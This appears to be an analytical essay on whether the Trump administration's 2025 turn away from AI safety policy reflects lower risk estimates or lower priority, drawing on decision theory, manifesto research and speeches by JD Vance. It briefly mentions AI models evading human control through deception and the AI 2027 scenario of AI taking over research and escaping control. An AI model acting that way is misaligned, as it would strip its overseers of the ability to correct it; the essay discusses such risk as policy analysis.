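# Lowered Risk Estimates or Lowered Priority: What US Officials' Statements on Advanced AI Reveal

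## What changed in US policy in 2025, and what is in dispute?

In 2025 the United States government stopped presenting catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of its leading concerns. In 2023 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration had promoted the technology while also trying to test it and contain its dangers. Donald Trump revoked the main order behind those efforts on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, and within the week made American dominance in AI the stated goal of federal policy. The reason for the change is less clear. Trump's officials may have thought a catastrophe unlikely, or they may have thought it likely enough to worry about but a lower priority than economic growth and competition with China.

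Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or comparable harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse is when people set out to do harm and AI helps them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives the examples of cyberattacks and newly designed pathogens. An accident is when a system fails in a way nobody intended, for instance while running part of a power grid. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. A person can take one of these risks seriously and consider another unrealistic.

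A risk estimate is how likely and how severe a person thinks a harm is. A priority is how much weight the person gives that harm against other aims when making a decision. Suppose two neighbors on a river cancel their flood insurance. One lowered their risk estimate after learning that a new dam upstream makes a flood much less likely. The other thinks a flood is as likely as ever but now gives it lower priority than a leaking roof, because there isn't money to deal with both.

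### The Biden order and what replaced it

Biden gave his position legal force in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). (An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature.) Biden opened the order by writing that AI had potential for "both promise and peril." Its strongest rule applied to companies building what the order calls dual-use foundation models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, now usually called frontier models. Defense One (2024) summarized the rule as requiring these companies to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order's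 definition of such models covered both misuse, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and powerful cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model evades human control through deception.

In November 2023 the government launched an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. Kraus recounts that Biden reached an agreement with China's Xi Jinping on limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions, and that the US announced an international network of safety institutes in late 2024.

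But the order also covered subjects other than catastrophe. Biden's opening list of harms includes fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, and a long passage in the White House text concerns AI that deepens inequities in hiring, housing and healthcare. A politician could therefore dislike the order for its equity provisions or its demands on business without having any opinion about catastrophe. According to Kraus, some Republicans take "AI safety" as a euphemism for a left-wing social agenda.

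Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg) among 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The reasons Trump gave for the whole list concerned diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, not AI. The revocation therefore provides almost no evidence of what anyone thought about catastrophic risk.

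Three days later, Trump issued a replacement specifically about AI, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Senior advisers had 180 days to write an action plan toward that goal. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actions that conflicted with the new policy or obstructed it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

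Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as an instruction to end every Biden measure regulating advanced models, but the text let agencies keep anything compatible with the pursuit of dominance. The AI Safety Institute survived under another name.

Officials explained the new order that day in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), where they complained of burdens on companies, lost innovation, government control and ideological bias. The only thing they called dangerous was Biden's order. At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, told reporters that the aim was "to dominate and to lead the world in AI," as Axios (2025) reported. Neither the new order nor the fact sheet includes any view of how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. The complaints may reflect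 a change of priorities, since they all concern the drawbacks of safeguards, but officials who thought the danger negligible would have made the same ones.

### Timeline to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance criticizes "hand-wringing about safety" at an international AI summit in Paris.
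- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan," the plan that Trump had ordered in January.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs a further order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry."
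- May 2026: After the AI company Anthropic reveals Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, the administration considers evaluating advanced models before release, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of frontier models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.
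- August 2026: The White House finalizes a voluntary testing framework. It had still not released the text in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump meets AI executives and says afterwards that several companies have signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work.
- 4 October 2026: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and of a new "Super Intelligence Force." NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) covers both this appointment and the accord.
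- October 2026: The task force starts work on a 120-day clock and tells AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- 3 December 2026: The task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord. Companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to the Semafor report that Political Wire quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

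### The officials

Trump signed the orders, but a small group did most of the work on the 2025 policy. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor and Trump fundraiser, became the White House "AI and crypto czar." Trump's December 2024 announcement gave him the job of making America "the clear global leader in both areas" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Michael Kratsios became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the president's science adviser, two posts that Physics World described in *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. Trump first assigned the action plan to Sacks, Kratsios and Michael Waltz, then national security adviser. When Waltz left that job in May 2025, Marco Rubio took it on while remaining secretary of state, so the finished plan carries the names of Rubio, Sacks and Kratsios. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, helped shape the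 plan. Howard Lutnick, as commerce secretary, oversaw both CAISI and the export controls on advanced chips.

Several of these people have since left or moved. Sacks's term as czar ended in March 2026 because the post was limited to 130 days of service, which he had not worked consecutively. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he would co-chair the president's council of science advisers with Kratsios. In September, CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that Krishnan would leave at the end of June to found an AI policy institution outside government.

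Vance remains vice president and has a seat on the new task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Lutnick came under pressure in November 2026 over advanced chips reaching China, but Trump said on 16 November that he did not plan to replace him as commerce secretary (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick*).

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, did not help write the plan but matters for 2026. She ran White House AI policy for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 6 November Trump announced that Wiles would move to a different role, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*. With this much turnover, policy could have changed between 2025 and 2026 without any individual changing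 their mind.

### The rival accounts

According to the lowered-estimate account, officials dropped safeguards because they came to think catastrophe was less likely, less severe or further off.

On the lowered-priority account, officials' estimate of the risk held roughly steady while other aims came to outweigh it. Most of the causes Kraus gives for the 2025 turn fit this account, including rivalry with China, industry lobbying and irritation at foreign technology rules. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the US chipmaker Nvidia's stock took record losses. None of this is a reason to think AI is less dangerous, and a tighter race might make it more so. But Kraus describes the pressures on officials from the outside, which doesn't show what they believed.

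On the narrowed-risk account, officials kept taking some dangers seriously, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, but dismissed others, above all loss of control. Goldman's reporting from May 2026 gives this account some support, since the administration presented its renewed interest in testing as a matter of immediate national security and said much less about existential danger. This account can also be combined with either of the others. For example, an official might think loss of control is a fantasy and also rank defense against bioweapons below growth.

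All three accounts assume that concern was once higher. That is true of the government as an institution, but it may not be true of the people in it, since none of the officials above had served under Biden. According to Fortune (2024), Trump was signaling on the campaign trail soon after Biden signed the AI order that he would scrap it, and in July 2024 the Republican platform promised repeal, objecting to the order's "Radical Leftwing ideas" and its effect on innovation. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 cannot explain a promise made six months earlier. The platform doesn't reveal anyone's estimate of catastrophe, but it makes it quite possible that the new officials never shared the Biden administration's view. If so, the government's apparent estimate changed because voters replaced one group of people with another, not because anyone became less worried.

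The officials may also hold different views. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" that the new task force would have to reconcile, so an explanation could be true of Sacks but not of Lutnick.

### What depends on the answer

The accounts differ on what would change an official's mind. The neighbor who trusts the dam should buy flood insurance again after learning that the dam is cracked. A lower premium would do little, because this neighbor doesn't expect a flood. The neighbor with the leaking roof already expects one, and should respond to a lower premium.

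Likewise, an official with a low risk estimate should respond to new evidence of danger, such as a serious incident or a model that evades its operators in a realistic test. This holds whether the estimate fell in 2025 or was always low. An official with other priorities should respond more to safeguards that interfere less with those priorities, such as tests that don't delay a product, or an agreement that also binds Chinese companies, so that caution no longer means falling behind. An official who fits the narrowed-risk account would need evidence about the particular danger they dismiss. Another demonstration of AI-assisted hacking would confirm what they already think, but wouldn't change their view of loss of control.

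These are differences of degree. The neighbor with the leaking roof would also buy insurance if the river were already rising, and the one who trusts the dam might accept a policy that cost almost nothing. Moderate changes in the evidence or the cost make it easiest to tell the accounts apart, especially when the other stays fixed.

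## Why can a policy not show by itself what officials believed?

When officials repeal a safeguard, the public learns that they no longer thought it worth having. Several different changes of mind could have led them there, and a simple model of the decision helps to keep these apart. Suppose officials adopt a safeguard when the harm they expect it to prevent is worth more than the safeguard costs:

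p × e × L > c

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, e is the share of that risk the safeguard would remove, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and c is the safeguard's expense and other disadvantages, including falling behind rivals. Each is the officials' own figure and may be wrong. On the lowered-estimate account, p fell, or L fell because officials expected less harm, while on the lowered-priority account, c rose.

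No government decides by multiplying numbers like this. But anyone who infers from a repeal what officials believed relies on something like the formula, and writing it out shows how many assumptions that inference requires.

### One repeal, four explanations

In an invented example, officials put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. They think a testing rule would remove 10% of the risk, and they value the loss at $50 trillion. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.10 × $50 trillion, or $100 billion. The rule costs $60 billion, so they adopt it.

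Now suppose a rival country catches up, and officials start to care more about any delay to American companies. They now put the rule's cost at $150 billion. Its benefit is still $100 billion, so they drop the rule, although they are as worried about catastrophe as before.

Suppose instead that the cost stays at $60 billion but officials lower their estimate of p from 2% to 1%. The benefit halves to $50 billion, so they again drop the rule, and an observer sees the same repeal in both cases.

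A fall in e has the same effect. Officials may reason that Chinese companies will build dangerous systems whatever American law requires. If those systems account for half of the danger, the testing rule removes only 5% of the risk. The benefit is again $50 billion, so officials drop the rule even though p is still 2%. "This rule won't make us safer" is easy to mistake for "there is no danger." An official could even become more frightened and still give up on the rule. If p rose to 3% because of an arms race while e fell to 2%, the benefit would be only $30 billion.

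The loss L is harder to interpret, because it combines how much harm officials expect with how much they care about it. Suppose the $50 trillion stands for five million deaths, valued at $10 million each. Officials who come to expect half as many deaths have lowered their risk estimate. Others may still expect five million deaths but give each one half the weight, perhaps because the deaths would come after they leave office. These officials have lowered the priority of the harm. Either change cuts L to $25 trillion and the benefit to $50 billion, so officials end the rule.

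### What keeping a cheap safeguard shows

Keeping some protections against a danger does not by itself show that officials still believed in it, even though it may seem that they would otherwise have had no reason to keep them.

A much smaller safeguard might cost $1 billion and remove 1% of the risk. With L at $50 trillion, that reduction is worth p × $500 billion, which covers the cost as long as p is at least 0.2%. So officials who keep this safeguard reveal, at most, that they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% or higher. Keeping it cannot show that their estimate stayed the same, because they might still think the chance is 2% or might have cut their estimate from 2% to 0.3%. The same limit applies to each of the safety measures that the AI Action Plan kept.

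If a safeguard is also useful for something else, officials' support for it does not show even a minimum level of risk that they believed in. A government laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities may also help the army choose which models to buy. Officials who valued that help at more than $1 billion would keep the laboratory even if they thought catastrophe impossible.

The American judge Richard Posner made a calculation of this sort in a talk that the magazine Reason reported. He imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans and put the loss at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and another $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Posner divided the spending by the loss and got an implied yearly probability of 1 in 500,000, but he said the real probability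 was much higher.

Posner leaves e out of his division, which amounts to assuming that the research would remove the whole risk. If officials thought it would remove 1% of the risk, the same budget would imply a probability of 1 in 5,000. They may also have thought the research was worth far more than $2 billion but doubted that laboratories could use more money. The figure of 1 in 500,000 is therefore another lower bound, and it doesn't show that anyone in government thought the probability of bioterrorism was that low.

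### When choices do reveal beliefs

Philosophers and economists have long asked when a person's choices reveal their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Frank Ramsey proposed sufficient conditions in 1926 without giving a full proof, and Leonard Savage published a much more influential set in 1954. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among possible acts meet his conditions, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a scale of how much the person values each outcome, fits those preferences.

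If someone can bet on heads or tails for the same prize and chooses heads, they presumably think heads is more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to them however the coin lands. Savage needed that assumption in a general form, so his axiom of State Neutrality makes a person's ranking of outcomes independent of the state of the world in which they occur. Under another axiom, the size of the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

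These assumptions are hard to make about a catastrophe. Someone who won a thousand dollars by betting on mass death might not be alive to collect it, and the money would not be worth what it is in an ordinary year. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that how much a person values something depends on what else has happened.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election, but thinks the victory would be so disastrous that no payoff collected after it would matter. This expert's bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the election.

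In another of Baccelli's cases, a surgeon called Mr. Smith is waiting for his wife to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He gives each outcome a 50% chance. If she died, he would become more cautious about money. Baccelli represents this by valuing x dollars at the square root of x if she dies and at x if she lives. Mr. Smith is offered a choice between $100 if his wife dies and $100 if another event occurs, one that he gives a 10% chance and that can happen only if she lives. He values the bet on her death at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other at 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think her death is the less likely event. With a prize of $9, the values are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he now seems to think her death is the more likely event, even though his beliefs have not changed.

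*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) sets out the general difficulty. A person may rank acts by adding up, over all possible states of the world, the probability of each state times the value of the act's outcome in that state. The ranking stays the same if we multiply the values in one state by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The person's choices therefore fit the original and the new probabilities equally well.

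In the simple model, an official who puts p at 2% and L at $50 trillion calculates an expected loss of $1 trillion. So does one who puts p at 1% and L at $100 trillion, or p at 10% and L at $10 trillion. These officials would make the same decision about every safeguard at every price, because the formula uses only the product of p and L.

Richard Jeffrey's theory, the best-known alternative to Savage's, avoids some of Savage's less realistic assumptions but does not guarantee that a person's preferences fit only a single set of probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same preferences can fit two sets that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is the right result, and that Savage got a unique answer only by imposing conditions that were too strong.

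Savage's theorem shows only that a person who meets all of its conditions chooses as if they held certain probabilities. Even such a person might not hold those beliefs, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits to Zynda and to Meacham and Weisberg.

### Asking instead of watching

When a person's choices are not enough to show what they believe, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement them with hypothetical choices. They assume that we also know what the person would prefer given a stated set of probabilities, and that these preferences are consistent with the person's actual ones.

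An official might be asked, "If you knew that the chance of catastrophe was 2%, would you keep the testing rule?" An official who would keep it at 2% but voted to repeal it must think the chance is lower than that. An official who would repeal it even at 2% could have voted for repeal without lowering their estimate.

This question is useful, but it doesn't fully solve the theoretical problem. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities, so it does not guarantee a single answer. Karni and Schmeidler designed another system that does guarantee one, but as Baccelli describes, it requires people to compare options that nobody could ever offer them. Mr. Smith would have to say, for instance, whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has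 failed." He can answer, but his answer would be a report of his feelings, not an observation of his behavior. Baccelli concludes that choices alone cannot identify the beliefs of someone who has no influence over the event. Officials do have some influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe, but how much they think they have is a further belief, which the model represents as e.

The economist Charles Manski made a more practical proposal in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). He argued that economists should stop guessing at people's expectations and ask people to state them as probabilities. To show why, he used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as a sign that people care about fairness.

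Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (selfish or strongly fair-minded) with three beliefs about how likely the responder is to accept various offers. Four of the types, two selfish and two fair-minded, offer exactly half, so an even offer doesn't reveal the proposer's values. One of the selfish types thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share on offer. With $100 to divide, this proposer expects 0.5 × $50 = $25 from an even split and less from any other offer.

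Another of Manski's examples concerns students deciding whether to stay in education. Suppose they ignore their own ability when they estimate how much they would earn with more schooling. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. It is easy to make the same mistake about officials by assuming either what they believe or what they care about, then inferring the other from a policy. Critics who assume that everyone in government shares the fears of worried AI researchers will interpret a repeal as indifference to mass death. Supporters who assume that officials care as much as anyone about preventing mass death will conclude that they must have had good reason to think AI safe.

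Since the early 1990s, economists have used surveys to ask people how likely they are to lose their job, become victims of crime or die by a certain age. Manski suggested letting people give a range when they are unsure, which would suit a question as uncertain as AI catastrophe. An official's probability estimate would be more direct evidence of belief than any repeal, although officials have more reason than most survey respondents to slant their answers.

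### Officials who do not calculate

The discussion so far has assumed that officials can be wrong about the world but reason correctly from their own beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which considers machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. They split the explanation of behavior into a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person gets from wants to actions, including any biases and mistakes.

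Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behavior is compatible with any reward, because there is always a possible planner that would produce that behavior whatever the person wants. Officials who repeal a safeguard may be competent and care little about the danger, or they may care a great deal but be bad at judging which rules help. Watching enough decisions in different situations resolves the ambiguity that matters for a perfectly rational agent, but it may not help when nobody knows how rational the agent is.

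Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem either. Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. To infer a goal from behavior, people also need prior beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Most people share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives.

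The idea of an official who wants a catastrophe and keeps failing to cause one is far-fetched. The result matters more as a warning about less obvious assumptions. The formula p × e × L > c, for example, assumes that officials weighed each safeguard separately. But Trump revoked Biden's AI order as a whole after a campaign promise, and officials may never have compared its costs and benefits. If they didn't, their estimate of p played no part in the decision.

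### What several choices can show

These are arguments against being certain what officials believed. In ordinary life, people do learn about each other from their choices. An observer who sees several choices that each require giving up a different amount can at least narrow the range of possible beliefs.

Suppose again that officials value the loss at $50 trillion. They keep a safeguard that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk, so their estimate of the risk, p, is at least 0.2%. They also keep one that costs $20 billion and removes 10%, which raises the minimum to 0.4%. But they drop the testing rule, which also removes 10% and costs $60 billion, so p is below 1.2%. These choices put their estimate between 0.4% and 1.2%. If the same officials earlier estimated the risk at 2%, their estimate has fallen.

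The weak point is the cost of the testing rule. If officials had come to put it at $150 billion because they now cared more about losing ground to China, dropping the rule would show only that p was below 3%, which is consistent with an unchanged estimate of 2%. Decisions about safeguards whose cost barely depends on competition are therefore the most informative. Officials who drop such a safeguard cannot plausibly cite competition with China as the reason, though they might still think the safeguard useless.

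Comparing safeguards against different dangers can test the narrowed-risk account, since officials may hold a separate p for each danger. If a safeguard against engineered viruses and one against loss of control cost the same, officials who keep only the first may well think loss of control is less likely. But they may also think that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, which would be a difference in e.

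A frightening enough incident would bring back the testing rule on either account, so officials' reactions to news distinguish the accounts only if the news reverses the particular change that led to the repeal. Suppose some officials cut p from 2% to 1% because they thought AI models had stopped improving. If the models then improve quickly, these officials should return to 2% and restore the rule at its old cost of $60 billion. Officials who had kept p at 2% but put the cost at $150 billion never assumed that progress had stopped, so the same news gives them little reason to restore the rule. They would restore it if the cost fell back to $60 billion, but officials at 1% would not, because they see a benefit of only $50 billion.

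Officials' reactions to new information cannot always separate their beliefs from their values. Karni and Schmeidler note that if two people make the same choices despite having different probabilities and values, they will still make the same choices after learning the same fact and updating correctly. An official who thinks catastrophe is half as likely but twice as bad as a colleague does would therefore keep making the same choices as that colleague.

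### What each account predicts

Evidence is diagnostic when it is clearly more probable under one account than under its rivals. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one account is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone initially thinks the lowered-estimate and lowered-priority accounts are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Officials then learn that AI models are improving faster than they had expected, and they restore a costly safeguard although its cost has not changed. Say this reaction has a 60% probability on the lowered-estimate account and a 15% probability on the lowered-priority account. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of the lowered-estimate account rises to 80%. These percentages are invented,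 and people would argue about them in a real case, but the ratio determines how much the odds change. Even an event as dramatic as the original repeal has a ratio close to 1, because both accounts make it likely.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten speeches in which officials repeat one agreed line provide little more evidence than one.

| Evidence | Lowered-estimate account | Lowered-priority account | Narrowed-risk account |
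|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Officials call catastrophe unlikely, mild or far off, and give reasons. | Officials talk about growth and China, and avoid the size of the risk or play it down. | Officials warn about bioweapons or cyberattacks and dismiss loss of control. |
| Cheap safeguards | Officials keep some, unless their estimate has fallen below the floor. | Officials keep most of them. | Officials keep those against dangers they accept and drop even cheap ones against the rest. |
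| Costly safeguards | Officials drop them even where the cost has not risen. | Officials drop those that they think have become too costly, above all where rivals would gain. | Officials may keep some against dangers they accept, and drop the rest. |
| Private talk | Officials are as relaxed as they are in public. | Officials admit to more worry than they show in public. | Officials worry about some dangers and scoff at others. |
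| Reactions to new evidence | Officials restore safeguards when events undercut their reasons for optimism, even at the same cost. | Officials change little until safeguards become cheaper or rivals accept them too, unless the danger looks far greater than before. | Officials change course on a danger they had dismissed only after evidence about that danger. |

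## What did officials say in public about the size of the risk?

In 2025, Vice President Vance and David Sacks both criticized people who worry about AI, but for different reasons. Vance mostly argued that the opportunity deserved more attention than the danger, while Sacks argued that the danger had turned out to be smaller than people had predicted. Neither gave a probability of catastrophe in these statements, so readers have to infer their estimates from what they asserted.

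The simple model, p × e × L > c, helps to sort such assertions. "Dangerous AI is decades away" is about likelihood or timing (p), "We can't afford to fall behind China" is about cost (c), and "China won't stop even if we do" is about whether a safeguard would work (e). The claim that people who warn of danger are after money or power is about their motives, which the model doesn't include. Only claims about likelihood, timing or severity are direct evidence for the lowered-estimate account, and only if the speaker once thought the risk was greater.

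### Emphasis and position

Political scientists have a similar problem when they use party manifestos to study what parties want. Budge (1992), in *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, found that only about 10% of the sentences in manifestos mentioned other parties. Most of the rest explained why some problem, such as unemployment or defense, was urgent. The manifestos therefore gave little support to the conventional view that parties take opposing positions on the same issues and each voter picks the party with the closest positions.

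In Budge's explanation, called saliency theory, politicians think that voters already associate each party with certain problems, so they emphasize the problems that favor their own party and play down the others. If crime comes up, a right-wing party talks about law and order while a reformist party talks about poverty, and they never quite contradict each other. Politicians may also avoid a subject that people feel strongly about. In 1964, British voters were divided over joining the Common Market, but Budge found that politicians did not stress it at all.

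How much a party stresses an issue is a poor guide to its position. Harmel, Tan and colleagues, in *Manifestos and the "two faces" of parties*, compared two sets of data on nine parties in Britain, West Germany and the United States. For one set, researchers counted the share of each manifesto's sentences that dealt with a topic. For the other, they read the relevant passages and rated the party's position from −5 to +5. If the two methods measured the same thing, the results should have correlated at about 0.8 or higher. Across the 11 issues, the strongest correlation, for state ownership, was 0.47 in absolute value, and the one for regulation was almost zero.

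The British Labour Party's 1970 manifesto shows how much emphasis and position can differ. Only 0.4% of its statements favored nationalization, but these were so emphatic that the researchers scored Labour at −4, one step from the extreme left. Harmel and colleagues suggest that parties write for both voters and members, and can change their emphasis to attract voters while keeping the positions their members care about. Dolezal and colleagues (2014), in *How parties compete for votes*, also measured emphasis and position independently when they tested saliency theory on Austrian manifestos.

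Officials would talk less about AI catastrophe if they had made it a lower priority, but also if they had stopped believing in the danger. The few sentences in which an official says how likely or severe a catastrophe would be are therefore more informative than a count of how often the subject comes up.

### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the theme an earlier conference was named after. Four of the 95 sentences in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) contain the word "safety," so his emphasis on it was very low by the manifesto researchers' method.

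None of those four sentences is about how likely a catastrophe is. After the opening, Vance said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. He then told his audience to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, because the rules might benefit the company and not the public. The remark about hand-wringing makes worry sound foolish, but a person can take a danger seriously and still think that worrying won't help.

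Most of Vance's speech was about the downsides of caution. He said that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off," and that restricting AI now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. He complained about European rules on online content and privacy. He also promised that AI would "never replace human beings" at work, a confident forecast, but only about jobs.

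Vance did describe AI as dangerous when hostile governments had it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would stop adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people." Someone who believed AI was harmless would be unlikely to say that, although Vance didn't specify which capabilities he meant.

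Near the end of his speech, Vance told a story about holding a saber that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but are tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He then called AI something "that could be conceived of as dangerous," and warned that holding back would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison fits misuse well but leaves out loss of control, because a saber can't act by itself. But Vance had just seen the saber, and may not have chosen the image with that distinction in mind.

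Vance followed the story with his only direct comment on how much weight safety should get. He said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window," but added that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. This is almost a statement of priority in the sense needed here, since it treats safety as one of several concerns when attention is limited and puts opportunity first.

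An official who privately thought the danger was negligible might have added the same sentence to avoid offending the other governments in the room, so it is only weak evidence for the lowered-priority account.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, took the concession more seriously. In *Emergency blog post*, written from the Paris airport after the speech, he thought Vance might accept very light regulation aimed at the most extreme risks, as long as large companies did not control it. He noted that Vance had gone further than a leaked draft of the summit's statement by acknowledging that there was something to worry about.

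However, Brundage inferred the part about extreme risks by elimination, since Vance had played down the other risks. Brundage admitted that this required some reading between the lines. The inference is fragile because Vance never mentioned engineered viruses, loss of control or any other extreme risk, and he may have dismissed the smaller risks without having thought about the extreme ones.

### Vance's interview with Ross Douthat

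Vance said more about the dangers of AI three months later, on the podcast of the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. The two men were in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). The interview was mostly about immigration, but *AI #117*, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the part about AI at length.

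Vance was as relaxed about jobs as he had been in Paris. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left America with more bank tellers than before, doing somewhat different work. He said truck drivers might work better hours and earn more. Zvi objected that this argument fails once AI can also do the new jobs that displaced workers would move into.

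Vance said he worried about "pretty much everything noneconomic." He spoke longest about loneliness and about teenagers who might come to like chatbots designed to hold their attention more than they like other people. He also said he was worried that people could wake up "very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity," with bank accounts no longer safe and AI disrupting communications in space.

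This claim is about likelihood and timing, and it points to a higher risk. Vance did not mention deaths, so it doesn't quite describe a catastrophe as defined here, but losing banking and communications at once could harm a society very badly. His words suggest that he had not decided AI was safe. In the same conversation, he expected AI to change the economy slowly but threaten security very soon, so his estimate evidently depended on which harm he was considering.

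Vance also told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on." Zvi identifies this as *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. Vance had therefore seen a detailed version of the argument for loss of control, whether or not he believed it.

Douthat then asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed "to be getting out of control in some way." He told Vance to leave aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario," a reference to the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

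In the simple model, this argument is about e and c, since an American pause would do less good and cost more if China carried on. Vance could have made it whether he put the chance of loss of control at 0.1% or 30%. But Douthat had given him an easy opening to call the scenario unrealistic, and he didn't take it. That is some evidence that he hadn't dismissed loss of control, though people often accept the premise of a hypothetical question just to answer it.

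Vance asked what would happen if China refused to pause, but he did not promise that the US would pause if China agreed. Zvi was pleasantly surprised and thought Vance seemed open to a joint pause, which goes further than what Vance said. Vance then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would provide it.

### Vance before he took office

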